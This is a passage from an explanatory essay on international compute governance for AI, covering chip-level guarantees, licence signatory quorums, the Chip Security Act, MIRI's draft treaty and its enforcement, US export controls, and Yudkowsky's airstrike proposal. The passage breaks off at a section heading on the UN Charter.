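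Petrie and colleagues want to combine these functions in a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a smaller processor that monitors all the data going in and out. This processor could certify that a training run stayed under a limit, or stop it from going over. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the processor would be simpler than the AI chip, so its makers could publish the design for others to check without giving away trade secrets. Nobody has built a complete flexHEG, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends licences and limits on linking chips as nearer-term steps.

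A rule built into the chip would affect both hardening and attacks, just as a limit on training would, because the chip cannot detect whether someone looking for software flaws will repair or exploit them.

### Limits on linking chips

A maker could also sell chips that communicate at full speed only within a small group. Each group could run finished models or support modest research, but its slow connections to other chips would make it poorly suited to a large cluster. Nobody would have to renew a permit or reveal what they were computing. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, five include connection limits like these, four include kill switches and three include offline licences.

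The low-bandwidth training described earlier would weaken this limit by letting groups work together over slow connections. A developer could also train several smaller models, each for a different kind of question, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues think this would produce a less capable system than a single large model, so an authority could partly compensate by setting a lower limit.

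### Who can refuse?

A chipmaker can decline to build any of these mechanisms unless a law compels it, and an exporting state can make any of them a condition of sale. The options open to the buyer and to the state that hosts the chips depend on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | How the buyer can refuse | How the host state can refuse | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with random returns | Keep the chip and face an investigation | Forbid companies to send chips abroad | They keep working |
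| Location check | Disconnect the chip | Block the signals | They keep working |
| Location lock | Decline the update, or not buy the chip | Ban the chip, or run its own servers if the chips accept them | They stop or slow down without an answer |
| Licence for all work | Decline the update, or not buy the chip | Ban the chip, or withhold its signature if it is a signatory | They stop when the licence runs out |
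| Proof of training | Withhold the records, which suggests a breach | Keep inspectors out | They keep working |
| Limit on linking | Not buy the chip | Ban the chip | They keep working in small groups |

If a mechanism only reports, a buyer who refuses to cooperate can keep using the chips, and governments have to settle the dispute. Once a licence or lock is installed, the buyer can no longer block enforcement by refusing, and whoever signs the licences or runs the servers controls how the chips can be used. A host state can still ban such chips, but a state that can't make its own would then have to do without them.

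### One signatory or several

The chip maker is the easiest choice to sign licences because it already signs the firmware. Petrie thinks the maker should only deliver licences, not decide who gets them, because a company might approve a risky customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. A single government would have laws and courts behind its decisions, but it could threaten to let foreign buyers' licences expire, for example in a trade dispute.

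Several governments could share the decision. A quorum is the number of them that must sign before a licence is valid. If there are n signatories and the quorum is k, then n − k + 1 of them have to refuse in order to stop the chips. With five signatories, the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Keys a thief must steal to forge a licence |
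|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five governments to sign is cautious when they are approving a risky training run. But when chips need a new licence every week, the same rule lets any one government shut them down by refusing to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough, so owners lose the use of their chips only if all of those states refuse. This protects owners well, but any one of the states could keep a dangerous project running, including its own, and a thief would need only one key.

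The signatories might also have to approve changes to the rules inside the chips. Requiring all of them to sign each change would stop any state from quietly weakening a limit, but it would also let a single state block a repair. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might discover a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign the update that fixes it. That state would then be the only one not bound by the agreement. They think this risk alone might lead some governments to reject rules built into chips and choose an agreement that relies only on verification.

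### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* suggests a fallback plan to cut the world's compute temporarily by 90 to 99%, giving people more time to prepare at a critical moment. Makers would put a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so the bodies could not single out or exempt a company.

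Under the all-or-nothing rule, no signatory could use the system to favour its own companies or punish a rival's, as it could with ordinary licences. But because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop nearly all industrial AI by withholding its signature, or threaten to do so and demand almost anything in return. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body had a one in a thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a cyberattack or an internal dispute, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one unintended shutdown a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to about 0.02%, but then two bodies would have to agree before anyone could slow AI down.

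A more immediate difficulty is that none of the AI hardware sold by the end of 2025 has the trusted chip. If the world's stock doubled every year, every new device had the chip and none of the old ones wore out, the system would take a little over three years to cover 90% of compute and nearly seven to cover 99%. Chinese makers would have to take part too. Even a 99% cut to the stock at the end of 2025 would leave about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in four or five months if somebody brought them together.

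Buterin favours hardening, but this proposal goes well beyond it. It would stop the chips of people who had done nothing wrong, and the defenders he wants to help would lose most of their compute along with the attackers. He accepts this because he thinks a year of serious effort in an emergency could achieve more than many years of ordinary work.

The earlier tests for pivotal acts apply differently to building this system and to using it. While makers and states install the trusted chips, many parties have to agree and little changes for developers, which fits Critch's description of a pivotal process. However, a state without its own chip factories might have little choice. When a single body withholds its signature, it changes the situation of almost every AI developer within a week. The next set of signatures would restart the hardware, so this step is far easier to undo than burning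 GPUs. Whether withholding a signature would be pivotal depends on what people achieved during the slowdown.

### Can rivals trust the same chip?

A quorum protects a state only if the chip accepts no other commands. The company that designs the chip, or the government that supervises that company, could add a backdoor, a hidden way to control the chip or read its data. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design the security parts together and justify each choice to one another. If the states couldn't cooperate that closely, each side could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

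Inspectors could also take finished devices apart to compare them with the published design. If they examined one in every 1,000 devices and 1,000 were compromised, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of those. With 10,000 compromised devices, enough for the hidden cluster described earlier, the chance would be over 99.9%. With 100, it would be about 10%, and a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a finished model.

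No state has yet had to decide whether to trust such a system, but governments are already arguing about backdoors, kill switches and much simpler ways of tracking chips.

### The Chip Security Act and the backdoor dispute

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to the American proposals for tracking chips but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected proposals for kill switches, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would find a way to use them.

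This objection is strongest against a secret switch that responds to a command. With an expiring licence, a thief who stole the signing key could keep chips running but couldn't use the key to shut them down. An attacker could still prevent renewals by destroying the regulator's keys or disrupting its offices, so the licence would also add a weak point. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that an American agency can switch off.

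Nvidia has accepted tracking much more readily than shutdown. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software only reads data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a small part of the world's stock. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it has not announced a start date. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has also not disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse.

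The bill moved slowly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, while the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement in November makes Foster's account more believable.

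On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval leaders needed to include the measure in the final version of the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The measure was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Laiba Rehman, a blogger without legal training, quotes the definition in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic inspections of a data centre would satisfy it. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.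 This is a fair criticism, since the random requests that Avellar and Grunewald describe work only if the owner can't prepare for them.

The text requires a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, but not a way to switch it off. A smuggled chip could therefore report its location from a data centre in China and continue to train a model.

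## How would a treaty limit compute among states that agree to it?

A chip that reports its location is useful only if some government has agreed to act on the report. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows in detail what an agreement between governments on compute might contain. It has fifteen articles, with notes that explain the drafting choices and the earlier treaties they borrow from. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

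### Limits on training runs

Each signatory would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from building it. Nobody knows how large a training run that would take, so the drafters set the limits below the size they consider dangerous with current methods.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
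| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The last rule is meant for models finished before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can stop people from using large clusters to improve them. People could still use the models as they are.

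A developer who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would first give the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP it would take to the treaty's technical body, an international staff of specialists. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. The body could also exempt work it considered safe, such as medical systems or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

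The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it would automatically count any unauthorised run that broke the limits as an attempt to build one. Inspectors could therefore establish a breach by counting operations, which is far easier than proving intent. A researcher who exceeded the limit to study crop diseases would face the same accusation as one who wanted to take over the world.

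### Where the chips may be

Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a site that its government had declared and inspectors could visit. The owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, while a smaller owner might have to move its machines into a shared building and use them over the internet. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't claim that chips were broken and secretly move them elsewhere.

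Governments would have 120 days to find and declare all these clusters. That seems too short for the smallest ones, since the draft allows two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Many signatories could unintentionally be in breach from the fifth month.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and factories that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Signatories could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders, which would give other states a reason to join. Allowing sales between signatories would be a large change for the United States, which currently restricts the chips that Chinese companies may buy. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because the drafters worry that a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. A chip lasts only a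 few years, but a factory can produce chips for much longer.

At the declared sites, inspectors would have to work out what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work the operator had reported. They could also require slow cables that let the chips answer users' questions but not train a large model. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

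### Limits on research

The draft also limits research, because better training methods would undermine both the FLOP limits and the slow cables. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from the drafters' institute, the restricted subjects include training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips, better ways to manufacture those chips, and methods that would greatly increase a general model's abilities or cut the compute it needs. The technical body would supervise some of this research and ban the rest. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation would stay legal.

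Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments could interview them and protect those who reported violations. An unfamiliar method in the code for a monitored run would also give inspectors evidence of forbidden research. Governments have taken similar steps with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone created it, and an international centre later offered Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

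The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that limiting compute alone would let progress continue through better methods. They add that an approach quite different from today's might need far fewer chips.

This reply explains why the plan needs a research ban but not whether the ban would work. A researcher doesn't need a 10-megawatt building to improve a training method, and anyone could run experiments below 10²² FLOP without telling an inspector. A government that wanted to cheat could ask a few trusted people to work in secret. The FLOP limits depend on the research limits, so the research ban is probably the weakest part of the draft.

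### Why other proposals allow a thousand times more

The two proposals mentioned earlier that set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would allow runs a thousand times larger than a ban at 10²⁴ would. GPT-4 was the first model to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the higher limit, and only about 30 models had done so by 2025. A ban at 10²⁷ would therefore not affect most developers, while a ban at 10²⁴ would stop companies from training replacements for many of the models they already sell.

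Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so every limit is partly a guess about where danger begins. Scher and colleagues think a limit that is too high could be disastrous, and they are willing to give up some useful AI to avoid that. Their proposed limit is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the leading edge in August 2025. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below current levels. The United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under it.

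How low the limit must be also depends on how long it has to last. If methods improve threefold a year, then in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would delay such models by about six years, while a limit of 10²⁷ would allow them immediately. The higher limit might be enough for a pause of a year or two. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they need a lower limit and restrictions on research as well.

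A high limit is much easier to police than a low one, because small hidden clusters would take years to exceed it. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Governments might likewise prefer a higher compute limit because they could check compliance with it.

Proposals also differ in how they treat existing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would start with licences and limits on linking chips together, while Scher and colleagues would start by sending inspectors to buildings, because owners could refuse to update older chips. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues think this does little to reduce the danger, which depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

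### Who decides that a state has broken the rules?

The technical body would do the daily work under a Director-General. An executive council would set policy, control the budget and approve surprise inspections. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, though they could admit others. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a limit alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval.

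A state accused of a breach would have five days to answer. Any signatory could also ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. The council could act as a neutral arbitrator. If it confirmed the breach, it could require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. In the most serious cases, signatories could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks. The council would review whether such an attack was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed.

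This procedure could work against a state that the United States and China both wanted to restrain. It would work badly if one of them accused the other, because the council would consist of the accuser and the accused, with no neutral arbitrator. Approving a surprise inspection seems to require consensus, which would let either country block one on its own territory, and neither would vote for sanctions against itself.

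The draft deals with this by relying less on the council. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to check the other, and any signatory with credible evidence could act against an attempt to build superintelligence. Some American–Soviet arms treaties also left each side responsible for checking the other. Ultimately, if either power breached the treaty, the penalty would be whatever the other was prepared to do alone.

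### The hidden cluster in a signatory state

If a company in a signatory state has hidden the cluster of 10,000 chips from its government, the government can deal with it under national law. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and a compute treaty would need similar laws. Police could search the building, and a court could hear the owner's defence.

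If a forbidden run was under way, the government would have to stop it and report it to the technical body, which would decide whether it could ever resume. The government could leave the chips intact, adding them to the register and putting inspectors in the building, or moving them to a site that already had inspectors. If the US government took the chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owner. Other US industries already work under similar supervision. The nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present.

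This is ordinary regulation by the earlier tests, much like a national licensing law, although the company's consent is less direct. For example, if the Director-General lowered a limit in an emergency, the change could bind the company before its country's parliament had discussed it.

Now suppose the government built the cluster itself. Its 10,000 chips could perform 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the strict limit, before the five-day deadline for an answer. This matters less if the limit leaves a safety margin, as Scher and colleagues intend. With current methods, a model trained with that much computation would probably be no more dangerous than many that people already use. But the procedure would be too slow if a dangerous model needed only a little more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

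If the government held no seat on the council, the United States and China could decide together that it had broken the treaty and choose the penalty. It would have consented to this procedure when it joined, but enforcement would still be coercive, because the government would have no vote on the judgement and the penalty might include an attack on its territory. If the cluster were in China or the United States, the procedure would probably end in deadlock. The other power would then have to tolerate the breach, leave the treaty or act alone.

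A state could also leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and help the other members make sure it could not go on to build superintelligence. A state that left to build it would have little reason to help. Once outside, it would be in the same position as a state that had never joined. What members may do to outsiders is a separate question.

### Breaking out of the treaty

Even if no state cheats secretly, one might openly abandon the treaty and train a dangerous model before anyone could stop it. If American companies linked about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what the five largest owners held at the end of 2025, they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 days. The notice period for withdrawal would protect the other states only if the departing state waited for it to end before training.

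Scher and colleagues accept that their plan is riskier than destroying the chips and the factories that make them. A state without either might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. The plan keeps the chips so that people can continue using existing AI, and because the researchers thought governments would find such a treaty easier to accept. The council could also limit the number of new chips each year. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and determined governments could stop a breakout.

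Scher and colleagues are optimistic largely because of the chip register. Moving chips to known sites lets inspectors watch them and makes them easier to disable. Scher and colleagues see the ease of disabling chips as an advantage because a government has less reason to break the rules if it expects to lose its data centres for doing so. But a hostile state could also use the register to find targets. Governments would have to weigh that danger before signing, and some might keep clusters off the register because of it.

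### Two powers and everybody else

States without a seat on the council would give up more than the two states that run it would. A hospital in Kenya would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a diagnostic model with 10²³ FLOP, unless the technical body had exempted medical work, but no Kenyan inspector would have the same power over a hospital in Boston.

Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects where AI development takes place, that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. The council could invite other states to its debates, share secret information with them or make them members. The drafters expect powerful states to join only if the treaty suits their interests, and they leave the final list of members to negotiation.

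This is a better reason to give the United States and China seats on the council than to exclude everyone else. Adding members would make the council harder for the two powers to control, but the consensus rule would let every new member block inspections and penalties. Majority voting would avoid this, though the United States and China would be less likely to accept it. Taiwan is also a difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would be unlikely to treat it as an equal signatory. The drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and admit inspectors without signing, as it already does with nuclear safeguards.

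The council would also hold powers that a government could abuse, such as tracking researchers and, once suitable chips existed, disabling those chips remotely. How to limit these powers is a separate problem. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is riskier, because a handful of people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

### Would states agree?

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept such a treaty. They believe leaders would act if they understood the risk, since even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power. That prediction applies only to leaders who share the drafters' beliefs about the risk, and many experts put the risk lower.

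Neither the United States nor China has much reason to stop alone. The drafters estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years. Waiting would also make limits harder to enforce, because chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would also have to control who runs it, which would take more intrusive measures than limiting training.

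MIRI therefore suggests a gradual path. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for things such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. Later they would test inspection methods together and negotiate limits. Each step would be useful without the next, and an early failure would do much less harm than the collapse of a full treaty.

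### US–China talks in 2026

The two governments took up one of these steps in September 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the alert channel and a dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

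Compute limits were not on the published agenda. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected them to discuss how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give other countries a larger role. Agreement on what counts as a serious incident would help with a later treaty, but none of these measures would stop a training run.

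Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is therefore much weaker than a treaty with inspectors.

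In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The draft treaty would instead normally allow chip sales between signatories, so the United States would have to decide that inspections protected it better than keeping chips away from China.

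According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, China and the US had confirmed that the next round of their AI dialogue would be on the 27th, apparently of November. The article appeared before that date, and it remains unconfirmed whether the meeting took place.

Trump's position is unclear. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but he also said that both he and Xi want regulations, according to a Fox News report relayed in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has gone much further, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable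 future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The alert channel resembles the secure communications that MIRI's path includes, but the two governments have not announced that they will notify each other before large training runs. Such notices would be a modest next step, since neither country would have to admit inspectors or give up chips.

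## What may be done to a state that refuses?

Even if the United States and China moved from incident alerts to a full agreement on compute, it would bind only the states that joined. Scher and colleagues think the two powers could use their geopolitical influence and lead in AI to bring in nearly every other state. But a single state outside the agreement could still train a dangerous model, which could harm people anywhere. The members could respond by withholding chips and cloud computing, imposing sanctions, secretly disrupting the project or attacking it openly.

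### From refusing chips to using force

In a post about partial adoption, MIRI's governance team argues that a coalition could stop dangerous projects even if some states stayed out. It would first offer members the use of its monitored clusters for socially useful AI, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of taking part. States outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members might also ban imports of AI services from those states, because companies there could otherwise undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring.

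These restrictions would apply to services and people as well as goods. Inspectors would monitor members' chips so that customers in non-member states could not secretly rent them for a forbidden training run. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or supervise such work anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a handful of emigrants could transform a small programme. MIRI therefore also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire away.

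MIRI expects the chips outside the coalition to wear out and become obsolete, which would gradually strengthen the coalition's position, though better training methods would weaken it. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage through better methods. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a state with a hundredth of the coalition's compute would need a little over four years to match what the coalition could train at the start. An isolated state would probably take longer, since that rate reflects the work of researchers worldwide.

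If sanctions failed to stop a state that refused to comply, members could turn to what Scher and colleagues call protective actions, meaning sabotage, seizure or military attack. Any member could hack a project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre if it had credible evidence that a state, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could not use the attack to take territory, change the government or extract resources. It would have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

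These conditions would limit an attack, but the attacker would judge whether it had met them. The council of member states would review the decision only afterwards, when the data centre might already have been destroyed. The evidence might also be weak, because outsiders can detect a large training run more easily than they can learn its purpose. An attacker could mistake an oversized model of crop diseases for an attempt to build superintelligence.

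Some of the milder alternatives work only against former members, because a state that never joined would not have agreed to them. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that members could install kill switches in one another's clusters, or put important hardware in third countries that could confiscate it if a state left.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) justifies its proposed coalition by comparing it to a wartime alliance. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union against Germany. MIRI expects some leaders to be so drawn to the wealth and power superintelligence seems to promise that no threat will deter them. The coalition would therefore have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. Its members would accept the same limits, unlike the several countries that try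 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping their own.

The comparison is weakest when enforcement begins, because nearly all the alliances MIRI lists fought enemies who had already taken up arms. A state with an undeclared data centre has attacked nobody, and its neighbours may sincerely doubt that it is dangerous. MIRI concedes that people could object that the threat is neither clear nor external, but expects it to become clearer with time. Until then, the coalition would be using wartime measures against a country that many people consider peaceful.

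### The chip controls that already exist

The United States already restricts other countries' access to chips without their consent. It has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Destroying a country's chips harms it more than refusing to sell it chips, but in both cases a foreign government is deciding how much compute the country may have.

Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its parent was headquartered in one of 22 restricted countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

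These rules still let a Chinese company rent chips that stayed in Singapore or Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* (Singh, 2026) cites this estimate from a Nikkei Asia report.

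BIS, which enforces these controls, closed part of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a chip, this is

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

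An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict limit in the draft treaty, but 85 years to reach 10²⁷. A company that rented just under the threshold could therefore exceed the strict limit without an American licence but could not come near 10²⁷.

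The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre must ask BIS for permission if it later starts renting this much compute to a restricted company. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. A Malaysian company can therefore lose a Chinese customer under a US rule that neither Malaysia nor China agreed to.

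The United States can enforce this rule because the data centres will want more American chips. An operator that ignores the rule risks losing future supplies, but its existing chips keep working. A government that already had all the chips it needed could ignore that penalty.

The evidence on smuggling suggests that the controls leak but does not show how much. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law bars from China. Even if he is right, the companies might have rented the chips abroad.

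American agencies also disagree about enforcement. They suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several agencies wanted to put it on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department did not, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has asked why the department failed to act after a classified warning in May, and House Democrats are seeking records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A coalition of governments would find it harder still to agree on action against a country.

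A coalition that included China would have some advantages over the present controls. China would stop its own companies from selling chips to outsiders, and smugglers would lose their largest market. MIRI thinks it would then be virtually impossible for any outside country to make the most advanced AI hardware. The present controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry.

### Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes

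The best-known proposal to go beyond denial is Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in Time magazine. He wanted governments to shut down all large GPU clusters, cap the compute anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban.

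Critics accused him of wanting to use nuclear weapons. He answered that he meant conventional weapons, and that the allies should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation by the country they attacked. He agreed that an alliance announcing it would strike countries outside its treaty would be extraordinary.

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) applies the proposal to North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, diplomats should tell it plainly that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. He wants them to be plain because he thinks wars often begin when one side misjudges what will make the other fight. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the war.

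The essay, written after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also explains why Yudkowsky supports airstrikes by states but opposes violence by individuals. He argues that people in a well-run state can learn the rules and avoid punishment, but cannot predict which stranger might attack them. He also argues that private violence would fail, because if one company were destroyed, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers. In his view, only a worldwide ban could stop the development of superintelligence, and only states could enforce one.

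The practical argument against private violence is convincing, but it does not prove that an airstrike would be lawful. One reader pointed out that states can also use force unpredictably, and that predictable enforcement need not come from an established government. A foreign airstrike only partly passes Yudkowsky's test. A warning would make the strike avoidable, but the people living there would have had no vote on the rule, no court to hear their defence and no way to check the evidence.

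Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike on a data centre has an even chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2% chance of starting a war that kills a million people. The strike then kills 20,000 people on average through the risk of war. If the training run has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the strike saves 4 million lives on average. If the chance is one in a million, it saves only 4,000. The expected deaths from war equal the expected lives saved when the chance is about one in 200,000, and nobody can estimate the danger of a training run that precisely. People with different beliefs about AI will therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to one government.

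### What the UN Charter allows

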